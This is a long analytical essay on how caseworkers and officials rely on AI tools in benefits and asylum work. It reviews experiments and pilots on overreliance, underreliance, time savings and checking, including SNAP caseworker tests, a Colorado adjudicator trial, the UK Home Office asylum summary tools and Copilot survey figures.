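The published results on Caddy don't show how many wrong drafts its supervisors approved. To find that out, researchers have to give staff suggestions the researchers know are wrong and count how often staff accept them. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) did this with caseworkers who answer questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered correctly alone. They also rejected so many correct suggestions that they did worse than the tool.

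### How the experiment worked

Between May and July 2025 the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and SNAP was only one of many programmes they had to know.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers based the questions on government records of mistakes in real cases, such as missed income or misapplied deductions, and two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for a 65-year-old on a disability benefit but not for a 40-year-old without a disability.

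The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work without help and showed the other 94 a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful correct one and, where there was one, the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, so the results don't depend on how good the models of 2025 were. The researchers asked everyone not to use outside help, including Google and other chatbots.

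### What caseworkers did with the suggestions

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average in this group | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 49% |
| 53–73% | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 98% | 76% |

The questions were hard, and someone guessing would have got 20% to 25% of them right. Even poor suggestions helped on average, and the best ones raised accuracy by 27 percentage points.

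However, each group would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. In the top group, 2% of the suggestions were wrong, but 24% of the caseworkers' answers were. An agency review process with these results would add more errors than it removed. This fits Ben Green's view that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, but these caseworkers could not look anything up, which is a large part of what a real reviewer does.

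Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong suggestions on the 35 questions for which they had one. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and only 18.5% with a wrong one. (The paper's text gives the fall from 38% as 18 percentage points, but its chart shows 19.5.) On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 75% to 29.7%, a clear case of overreliance. The paper calls this a drop of about two-thirds, though it is closer to three-fifths.

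Wrong suggestions also sharply reduced accuracy on four questions where the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as in the medical travel example. Caseworkers got 33% of these right on their own and 7% right with a wrong suggestion. The heating grant answer to the man in supported housing was an error of this kind.

After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the actual number was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers who had seen 21 wrong suggestions were hardly more critical of the tool than those who had seen none. This is another reason not to treat staff ratings as evidence of accuracy. Years of experience made little difference to how well caseworkers did.

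### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers became more accurate as the tool did, but their accuracy began to lag behind the tool's once it was right about 80% of the time. Above 90%, better suggestions made little difference. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and it was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. When the tool was right every time, caseworkers still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

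The likely cause is that caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they did not adjust how much they trusted the tool. They followed its suggestions about as often when it was poor as when it was excellent. Caseworkers who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Each person seems to have started with their own level of trust and kept to it. The typical level was too high for a tool that was right 53% of the time and too low for one that was right 98%.

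Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct suggestions "the much larger problem" as chatbots improve. Their figures support this if all wrong answers count equally. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, staff would lose about 23 right answers per 100 questions by rejecting correct suggestions, and about three because of wrong ones. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Caseworkers can ask a colleague about a correct suggestion they doubt before advising the client, but they have no reason to keep checking a wrong one they believe.

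The suggestions did not save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 seconds without. In real use, caseworkers would also have to type the question and perhaps reword it. But a caseworker without a chatbot might normally spend ten minutes searching a policy manual, and the experiment did not allow such searches.

### How accurate a tool has to be before it helps

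The last column below gives a rough estimate of how often a tool must be right to do more good than harm. It is calculated from Gosciak and colleagues' figures, but they do not make this estimate themselves.

| Questions | Right without help | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
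| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds 10.4 points and a wrong one takes away 45.3, so it takes more than four correct suggestions to offset each wrong one. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, caseworkers break even when 85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*) = 75, which gives *p* = 81%. On hard questions, a correct suggestion adds 45.3 points and a wrong one takes away only 9.2, because caseworkers were already doing no better than guessing.

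This calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to a suggestion in the same way however often the tool is wrong. The steady rate of agreement supports that assumption. The calculation also assumes that a real tool's errors would be as convincing as those in the experiment, but the experts chose the most plausible errors they could find, so the true threshold may be lower. It treats a wrong answer as equally harmful with or without the tool, and it leaves out time.

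The figure for easy questions is especially uncertain because it comes from only four questions. Among the caseworkers who passed an attention check halfway through the test, the same calculation gives 86%. The researchers also classed questions as easy or hard by how well the unaided group did, so some questions probably counted as easy because that group did well on them by chance. This would make the threshold for easy questions look too high and the one for hard questions too low.

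Even so, the gap between 81% and 17% is far too large for these problems to explain. It means a tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether staff should use it. A tool that was right 76% of the time on every kind of question would raise accuracy on hard questions from 22% to about 55%, but lower it on easy ones from 75% to about 72%. An agency could reduce that harm by showing suggestions only when staff ask for them, since people are less likely to ask about rules they know well.

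Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That makes sense when staff know the rules or can look them up. But some of these questions are also hard, and a ban would remove help where caseworkers most need it.

### How far the results apply to real offices

The multiple-choice format may have made errors easier to catch than they would be with a real chatbot, which gives only one answer. The correct answer was always on the screen, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could compare it with the alternatives.

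Chatbots may also do worse on open questions. The researchers tested a real chatbot for caseworkers, made by the company Nava, on 89 of the questions. It got 85% right with multiple-choice options and 76% right without them.

The ban on outside help probably made caseworkers look worse at catching errors than they are. Nearly two-thirds said they normally used Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, though only about one in six consulted policy manuals that often. These sources would have helped some of them catch errors if they had taken the time to look. Some probably would not have, since 37% failed the attention check, which asked them to pick a particular wrong answer. The researchers kept these people in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

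Government staff who decide SNAP claims might be better than nonprofit staff at resisting wrong suggestions, because they cover fewer programmes and have more training in SNAP. But the questions came from mistakes that government agencies had made, so these staff don't always know the rules either. Their errors also directly affect decisions, whereas someone who gets bad advice from a nonprofit can still get the right decision if they apply anyway.

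### What happened when caseworkers used the chatbot at work

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen is Nava's evaluation lead and a co-author of the SNAP experiment. Unlike the suggestions in that experiment, the chatbot's answers cite the approved sources they draw on.

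Nava's main claim is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, which is a relative gain. In an experiment with prewritten suggestions, average accuracy rose from 49% without the suggestions to 70% with them. That is an increase of 21 percentage points, or a little over 40% of the starting figure. Because the claim rests on this experiment, it doesn't show that caseworkers in the pilot gave real clients more accurate advice.

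The pilot provides more evidence about whether people want to use such a tool. About 65% of the caseworkers with access tried it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the full evaluation, states that the tool made programme rules easier to learn. Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey.

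Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives several reasons for the low use, based on interviews and usage data. Some caseworkers checked clients' benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or preferred official websites. The chatbot also could not list local shelters and hotlines. Some caseworkers worried about outdated rules and wanted every answer to show when its information was last updated. This request is sensible because a date would help them spot wrong-source errors.

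Caseworkers who use a chatbot once a week get little practice at recognising its mistakes. But some of them already had a plan for the client and asked the chatbot to confirm the steps and documents before recommending the plan. This may be safer than asking the chatbot for an answer.

### Why people check, and why they don't

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Many did so because they had seen the AI make mistakes, were responsible for the result, or didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues. Others said they didn't check because they trusted the tool or the task was unimportant, and some thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI, which was to be quick. A few had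 checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

The survey covers the general public, and its authors work at Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that runs public service campaigns. But some of these reasons probably apply to caseworkers too, because an agency that buys a tool to save time gives its staff the same motive for not checking.

About 11% of those who answered said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to spot, such as omissions.

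People may also check less than they say. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts, several participants voiced doubts about the results but rarely verified them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure this. Researchers planted false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded people's mouse and keyboard activity. Those who resisted the false information tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after verifying the reply, while those who accepted it kept going back to the chatbot's text. An agency could use a simpler version by logging whether staff open the cited page before they send an answer, though staff may reasonably object to closer monitoring.

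The medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) gives an example of hard-to-verify output from benefits law. Researchers asked legal research tools whether each US state can recover overpaid SNAP benefits from a person's unemployment benefits. For Alaska, a Westlaw tool answered yes and cited three statutes and a regulation. None of the four authorised such recovery, but a checker would have had to read them all to find out.

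### Citations

Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers word-for-word quotations from policy documents, and are now testing whether this improves accuracy. Some evidence suggests that sources help people who use them. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants checked sources 30 times while answering questions with ChatGPT, and ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in only four of those cases. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind links.

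People don't always catch an AI's errors, even when they read the sources it cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

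The citations seem to have affected both results. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if at least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer, and 92% if none did.

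Twenty-three cases is a small number, and doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its citations as supportive, so the citations may not have caused the change. These doctors also committed to an answer first and then had to judge every passage, which is much more checking than most offices can expect. A passage can be about the right subject without proving the claim, as happened with the Alaskan statutes. It would probably help if a benefits tool quoted the exact sentence that settles the question and showed clearly when it hadn't found one.

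### Warnings and confidence scores

General warnings are easy to add but don't seem to do much. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. In a randomised trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnoses. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked such warnings and preferred instructions to double-check the results. Some wanted to know how to do that quickly. Gosciak and colleagues add that a warning could worsen underreliance by reducing trust in correct suggestions.

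More specific warnings seem to work better. In one experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. For example, an agency could warn caseworkers that its SNAP chatbot often confuses the rules for people over 60 with those for younger adults, but it would first have to audit the chatbot's answers by topic.

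Accurate confidence scores might reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because staff could accept the high-scoring suggestions and check the rest. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people judged an AI's accuracy better when its explanations reflected its actual level of confidence. But another experiment they cite, with 400 participants, tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that people had to work out from the advice. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after making a poor choice. Scores are least useful where staff and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, because the tool will give a high score to an error that already seems right to the caseworker.

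### Training and planted errors

Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed AI suggestions made clinicians less accurate even though they had been trained in how AI works. Knowledge of the subject may help more. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

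The first ten suggestions shown to the radiologists were all correct, to build their trust. Office reviewers similarly become less careful when a tool makes few errors for months.

To keep reviewers alert, managers could plant known errors in some drafts, record who catches them, and remove any missed errors before the drafts reach citizens. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tests planted errors for this purpose, so it is unclear how well this would work. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers who saw many wrong suggestions did not become more sceptical, probably because nobody told them which ones were wrong. This suggests that managers would need to tell staff soon afterwards which errors they had missed.

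Planting errors would let an agency measure how well reviewers catch them, even if it didn't improve their performance. If the agency planted 50 errors and reviewers caught 30, it could estimate that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions. An agency that planted only invented form numbers would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

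## Do caseworkers save time once they have checked the AI's work?

Chatbot suggestions saved no time in the SNAP experiment, but caseworkers there were answering test questions, with no file to read and no manual to search. Two other studies timed staff on work much closer to their normal jobs, on unemployment benefit and asylum claims. In a randomised trial in Colorado, an AI tool saved almost no time, apparently because staff spent so long editing its drafts. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, found that AI saved caseworkers 23 minutes on one task and 37 on another. However, the first figure leaves out the time specialists spent checking the AI's summaries before caseworkers saw them.

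### The Colorado trial

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an official called an adjudicator decides whether they lost their job through no fault of their own. The former employer may give a different account. The adjudicator then sends written questions to one side or both, and the exchange can take weeks. For example, if a care worker writes that she quit over staffing and safety, the adjudicator needs to know what happened and whether she raised the problems with her manager.

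*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this step that a Stanford team developed with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. The team had watched adjudicators at work and noticed that many kept their own banks of questions, for instance in a spreadsheet, and copied and adapted them for each claim. The tool uses the claim and the employer's reply to suggest topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics, adds any instructions, and gets a list of draft questions to edit, delete or add to.

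Claimants' data could not leave the department's secure system, so the team used a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on questions from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A stronger model's output might need less editing, but many agencies face the same limits on where they can send data.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, with the tool one week and without it the next, and the researchers randomly chose which came first. This crossover trial compares each adjudicator with themselves, which is useful because adjudicators' work varies so much. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

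Software recorded how long each draft took. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then judged which of two questionnaires for the same claim would be better to send, making 1,598 comparisons in all. They did not know whether a person, the model or both had written each one.

### Where the time went

Drafting was 4 seconds faster on average with the tool. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time. The published figures imply a margin of error of less than a minute either way, so the trial does not rule out a small saving, but a saving of several minutes per questionnaire is very unlikely.

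The tool seemed to speed up some claims, mainly those that were already quick. When a claim contained little information or needed no further questions, adjudicators said the tool helped them confirm this and move on. On complex claims, the model produced a draft quickly, but adjudicators then spent the time saved refocusing it on the facts that mattered. Magesh and colleagues base this explanation partly on what adjudicators told them, and do not report editing time separately.

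Checking AI-written questions could take an adjudicator as long as writing them. Suppose an adjudicator has read a claim and needs six minutes to write four questions. The tool writes five in a few seconds, but one covers something the employer has already explained, another is vague, and a third is about a minor complaint. Comparing each question with the claim, rewriting two, deleting one, and thinking about what is missing could easily take six minutes too.

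Adjudicators sent the model's draft questionnaire without changes only 22% of the time, and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. Their editing was worthwhile, because reviewers strongly preferred the edited questionnaires to the unedited drafts. An agency could probably have saved time by telling staff to edit less, but the questionnaires would have been worse.

The finished questionnaires were no better on average than those the same adjudicators wrote alone. They were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. The tool might therefore shift some work onto claimants and employers, who would have to answer the extra questions, but a good extra question could avoid a second round of letters. The trial used old claims and nobody sent the new questionnaires, so it couldn't test this, or whether the tool would lead to faster decisions or fewer appeals.

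All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly and the other two sometimes. A department that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it, although only half of the adjudicators thought it saved them time.

### Why the tool looked better than past work

In 54% of comparisons, reviewers also preferred the model's unedited questionnaire to the one the department had sent. They preferred the department's in 31% and rated the two equally in most of the rest. There were only 90 comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

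But adjudicators who worked without AI during the trial also beat the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. An improvement of about the same size therefore happened without the tool. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, because the department did not choose them at random.
- The trial may have made the work easier. Adjudicators had no backlog to clear, and they could see all the relevant information on one screen.
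- They may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. If the eight were unusually good, the tool might help their average colleagues. If the single screen helped, the department could build one without AI. If people took more care because they were in a study, the improvement may fade once the study ends.

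Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality in practice, especially when claims surge and agencies hire many inexperienced staff, as in the pandemic, when the share of US unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. The researchers may be right, because even an unedited draft might be better than what a rushed beginner would write. But the trial did not test rushed beginners, who might edit less and miss the problems that these adjudicators corrected.

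Some evidence suggests that the tool helped weaker performers. Two adjudicators said it often found topics they would otherwise have missed, and they asked roughly one more question per claim when they used it. Reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote alone. Their unaided work ranked well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This matters because claimants' benefits should not depend on which adjudicator gets their file.

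The result covers only two adjudicators. The researchers suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff, but they grouped adjudicators by their survey answers, which doesn't show that these two had less experience. The benefit was also in quality, so it isn't evidence that the tool saves time.

### The Home Office pilots

It is fairly safe to have a language model draft questions for an adjudicator to ask, because the adjudicator can delete any bad ones and the claimant's own account is still on file. Summaries of asylum interviews are riskier, since a caseworker may rely on one and never learn what it left out.

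The Home Office has two AI tools for asylum casework, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of pilots in 2024.

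| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| **Caseworkers with the tool** | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| **Caseworkers without it** | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool** | 334 | 270 |
| **Cases logged without it** | 95 | 214 |
| **Average time saved per case** | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. They also saved about 12 minutes of policy research before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

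These savings are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than Colorado's. The Home Office chose offices based on their availability and does not report assigning caseworkers at random. It also relied on participants to log their own times, which it acknowledges may be inaccurate. In the summary pilot, participants logged only about three cases each per eight-week phase, so some cases probably went unlogged. The Home Office gives no margin of error for either saving.

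Reviewers also checked a sample of the decisions in each pilot, and a similar proportion passed with and without the tool. In the summary pilot, none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. However, the evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions checked. With 50 in each group, for example, chance could easily explain a rise in failures from 10% to 20%. Specialists had also already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the check is little evidence of what happens when a caseworker gets a bad one.

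The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to see whether they were relying too much on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but people may not notice this kind of influence. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers' estimates of how often the chatbot was right were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

In a survey after the first phase, 77% of users said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. Only 26 people replied, so 23% is about six people. Some also complained that the summaries saved little time because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

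### How much time the screening could have cost

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The 23 minutes therefore apply only to the summaries that passed. For every 100 summaries the tool produced, caseworkers used 91 and saved 91 × 23 = 2,093 minutes, or about 21 minutes per summary produced. If the specialists also took 21 minutes to check each one, the Home Office saved nothing overall. It hasn't said how long they took, but its figures allow a rough calculation for different checking times:

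| Specialist's time per summary | Net result per summary produced |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16 minutes saved |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes saved |
| 21 minutes | No time saved |
| 72 minutes | 51 minutes lost |

The last row assumes that a specialist spends as long on the transcript as a caseworker without the tool. This is probably too pessimistic, because the specialist doesn't have to decide the claim. But checking a 50-page transcript in 21 minutes leaves 25 seconds for each page. At that speed, a checker might spot that the summary names the wrong country but miss that it omits the claimant's second arrest.

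If the Home Office always meant to stop this screening after the pilots, it would be unfair to count it as ongoing work. But the pilots don't show how well the tool works without it. Caseworkers who know that nobody has screened a summary may need to spend longer checking it, and if they don't, more errors could reach the decision stage.

The policy search figure is easier to accept as a net saving. The Home Office doesn't mention any screening of the tool's answers, and caseworkers still had to open the full country note. If they did this and logged the time, the 37 minutes saved is already net of their checking. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but only 54% said they would keep using it, which is surprisingly low for a tool that saved them over half an hour per case.

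### What changed when the tools went into general use

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025. The summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) had reported a planned launch in January. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, has uncovered much of what is publicly known about the launch.

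In a written answer to MPs in March 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris repeated the 23-minute saving without mentioning that specialists had screened the summaries (Norris, 2026). But in an answer about error rates on 20 April, Norris described the screening and gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%.

An MP then asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. On 28 April, the day after the launch, Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He said the usual quality checks on interviews and decisions would continue, and that the department was setting up further evaluation and a way for staff to report problems. He did not mention anyone checking summaries before caseworkers used them.

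Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It found that Home Office specialists checked only about 0.3% of the AI summaries produced between April and July. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts this at 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of the 203, 22% failed a first assessment. Specialists looked at 56 summaries in a second stage and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the 203.

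Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but it is not clear exactly what counted as a failure, so the specialists may have applied a stricter standard. The 203 summaries are only 0.3% of the total, but if the Home Office chose them at random, they are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. The total number of summaries hardly affects this margin.

A sampling audit leaves almost every faulty summary in use. If there was a summary for each of the 70,000 cases and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers received more than 10,000 bad summaries in four months. The staff feedback inbox received seven reports in a similar period (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). Even if all seven were about summaries, caseworkers must have missed most of the faults or not reported them.

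If the Home Office went back to screening every summary, the higher failure rates would also reduce the time the tool could save. The saving would be about 20 minutes per summary with 15% rejected and about 18 minutes with 22% rejected, before subtracting the time spent screening. These estimates still use the pilot's 23 minutes because the Home Office has published no new timings since the launch.

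Checks on the policy search tool have weakened. Norris told MPs in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August his colleague Anna Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. The Home Office could resume checks fairly easily, because the system logs every question and the logs can be audited, according to an answer published on Parallel Parliament.

A recent tribunal case shows why caseworkers need to open the country note itself. The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's claim partly on the basis of a country policy note (CPIN) dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco could protect her. Neither the judge nor the department's country policy team could find the note. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* quotes the ruling that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". The judge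 thought the letter looked like AI output, but nobody has established that the policy search tool or any other AI was responsible.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to its analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%.

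These figures are not good evidence that the tools failed, because the number of decisions also depends on how many people apply and how many caseworkers there are. EIN reports that, according to inspectors, 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42%, and that those who left had typically been in the job for only about 11 months. Having to replace staff at that rate could easily cancel out an hour saved on each case.

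### Should claimants be told?

The Home Office doesn't tell asylum claimants that it has used AI on their case. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they never see the summary.

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process*, which it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. According to EIN's summary, *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants how it uses AI and to give them the AI summaries, especially since claimants are well placed to correct mistakes about their own lives. They say that failing to inform claimants "is likely to be unlawful".

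The barristers also argue that the Home Office may have a duty to investigate how accurate the tools are and whether it could save the same time without AI. They warn that a caseworker who relies on a summary without reading the underlying evidence may overlook something the law requires them to consider, or could base the decision on a factual error if the summary is wrong. Data protection and equality law raise further questions, such as whether claimants can get inaccurate personal data corrected.

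This argument comes from lawyers working for a campaign group, not from a court ruling. But some of the lawyers' complaints about secrecy are hard to dispute. Open Rights Group found in October that neither tool had an entry in the government's public register of algorithms. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles of the UK's AI Playbook and gave the timing of the pilots as the reason. The Playbook came out after the pilots ended but before either tool went into general use.

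Norris told MPs that the department had assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, and that it planned to publish an updated equality assessment after launching both tools. According to Open Rights Group, the department has so far released the data protection assessments only with parts blacked out.

The Home Office's main defence is that trained caseworkers still decide asylum claims and use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. A spokesperson told WIRED this in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), and added that the department regularly monitors the tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information but won't confirm whether it plans an inspection.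 It noted that it had found one of the tools to be of varying reliability the year before.

The Home Office's defence is good if caseworkers really do read the whole transcript, because they can notice what the summary leaves out. But as Illingworth observes, the 23 minutes that the Home Office claims to save are minutes caseworkers would have spent reading transcripts. They could still save time by reading the whole transcript once and later using the summary to refresh their memory, which is how some users in the pilot described it. Others might read the summary first and then skim the transcript. The pilots' time logs can't show how common each habit was, and only the first is consistent with the Home Office's defence.

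Alsherif and Deen state that caseworkers don't have to check summaries against the original, while the minister says they must read all the evidence. Both can be true, because a caseworker can read a summary and the original without comparing them. The Home Office could learn more by recording how much of each transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

### Why the two studies reached different results

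The most important difference is probably which checking time the researchers counted. In Colorado, the person who used the draft also corrected it, and the software timed all of that work. In the Home Office's summary pilot, specialists did much of the checking before the caseworker started, and the results do not include their time. Including it could reduce the 23-minute saving to almost nothing or leave most of it intact.

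The tasks also differed in how much time the tool could save and how hard its output was to check. A Colorado questionnaire has about four questions, and the adjudicator has to understand the claim before sending any of them, so the tool can't save much writing. An asylum transcript takes over an hour to review, and a summary could save a lot of that time, but it is much harder to check than a draft question. An adjudicator who has read the claim can judge a draft question fairly quickly, whereas finding what a summary omits means going back through the transcript. Policy search may be the best of the three uses, because the tool replaces a long search and the caseworker only has to check the passage it finds.

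Staff experience may also have mattered. Colorado's adjudicators were relatively experienced, and several could probably have written good questions without much effort. The Home Office says finding policy information is especially slow for new decision-makers, and its high turnover means it has many of them. A real saving of 37 minutes is therefore more plausible there than in an office where most staff are experienced.

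Finally, the Home Office's methods were more likely than Colorado's to produce a favourable result. People who like a tool may underestimate how long they spend using it, and without random assignment, the caseworkers who got the tool may have been faster to begin with. If Colorado had relied on its adjudicators' opinions and a comparison with old questionnaires, it would have reported that everyone found the tool useful, half thought it saved time, and quality had improved.

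The Home Office could repeat Colorado's design without much difficulty. It could randomly assign caseworkers to work with or without summaries each week, record their time with software, and add the hours specialists spend checking. Reviewers who don't know which decisions involved a summary could then compare each decision with the full transcript. To estimate the tool's effect in general use fairly, the department would have to give caseworkers the summaries as they now receive them, including the faulty ones. That would be risky in live asylum claims, but the trial could use cases the department has already decided, as Colorado's did.

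## Do the savings reported for general office assistants hold up?

The tools in Colorado and at the Home Office each did one job. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a general assistant in Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams that staff use to draft emails, summarise meetings, search files or make slides. Government trials of Copilot have produced the most quoted savings figures, above all the UK's 26 minutes a day. Nearly all of these figures rely on staff estimating their own time savings. This method is weak, because Colorado's adjudicators all rated their tool useful even though it saved them almost no time.

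Copilot probably saves office staff some time. But 26 minutes looks too high for the average licence holder, and none of the trials showed that a department got more work done.

### The 26 minutes a day

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2025) reports that users in a trial across 12 UK government organisations estimated saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days over a year. The organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, a survey asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS calculated the average from 7,115 replies, using the midpoint of each range and counting the top range as 60 minutes.

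Keen users were probably more likely to reply. Only 2% of those who answered had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the roughly 12,900 people who didn't reply saved nothing, the average for all licence holders would be about nine minutes. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered.

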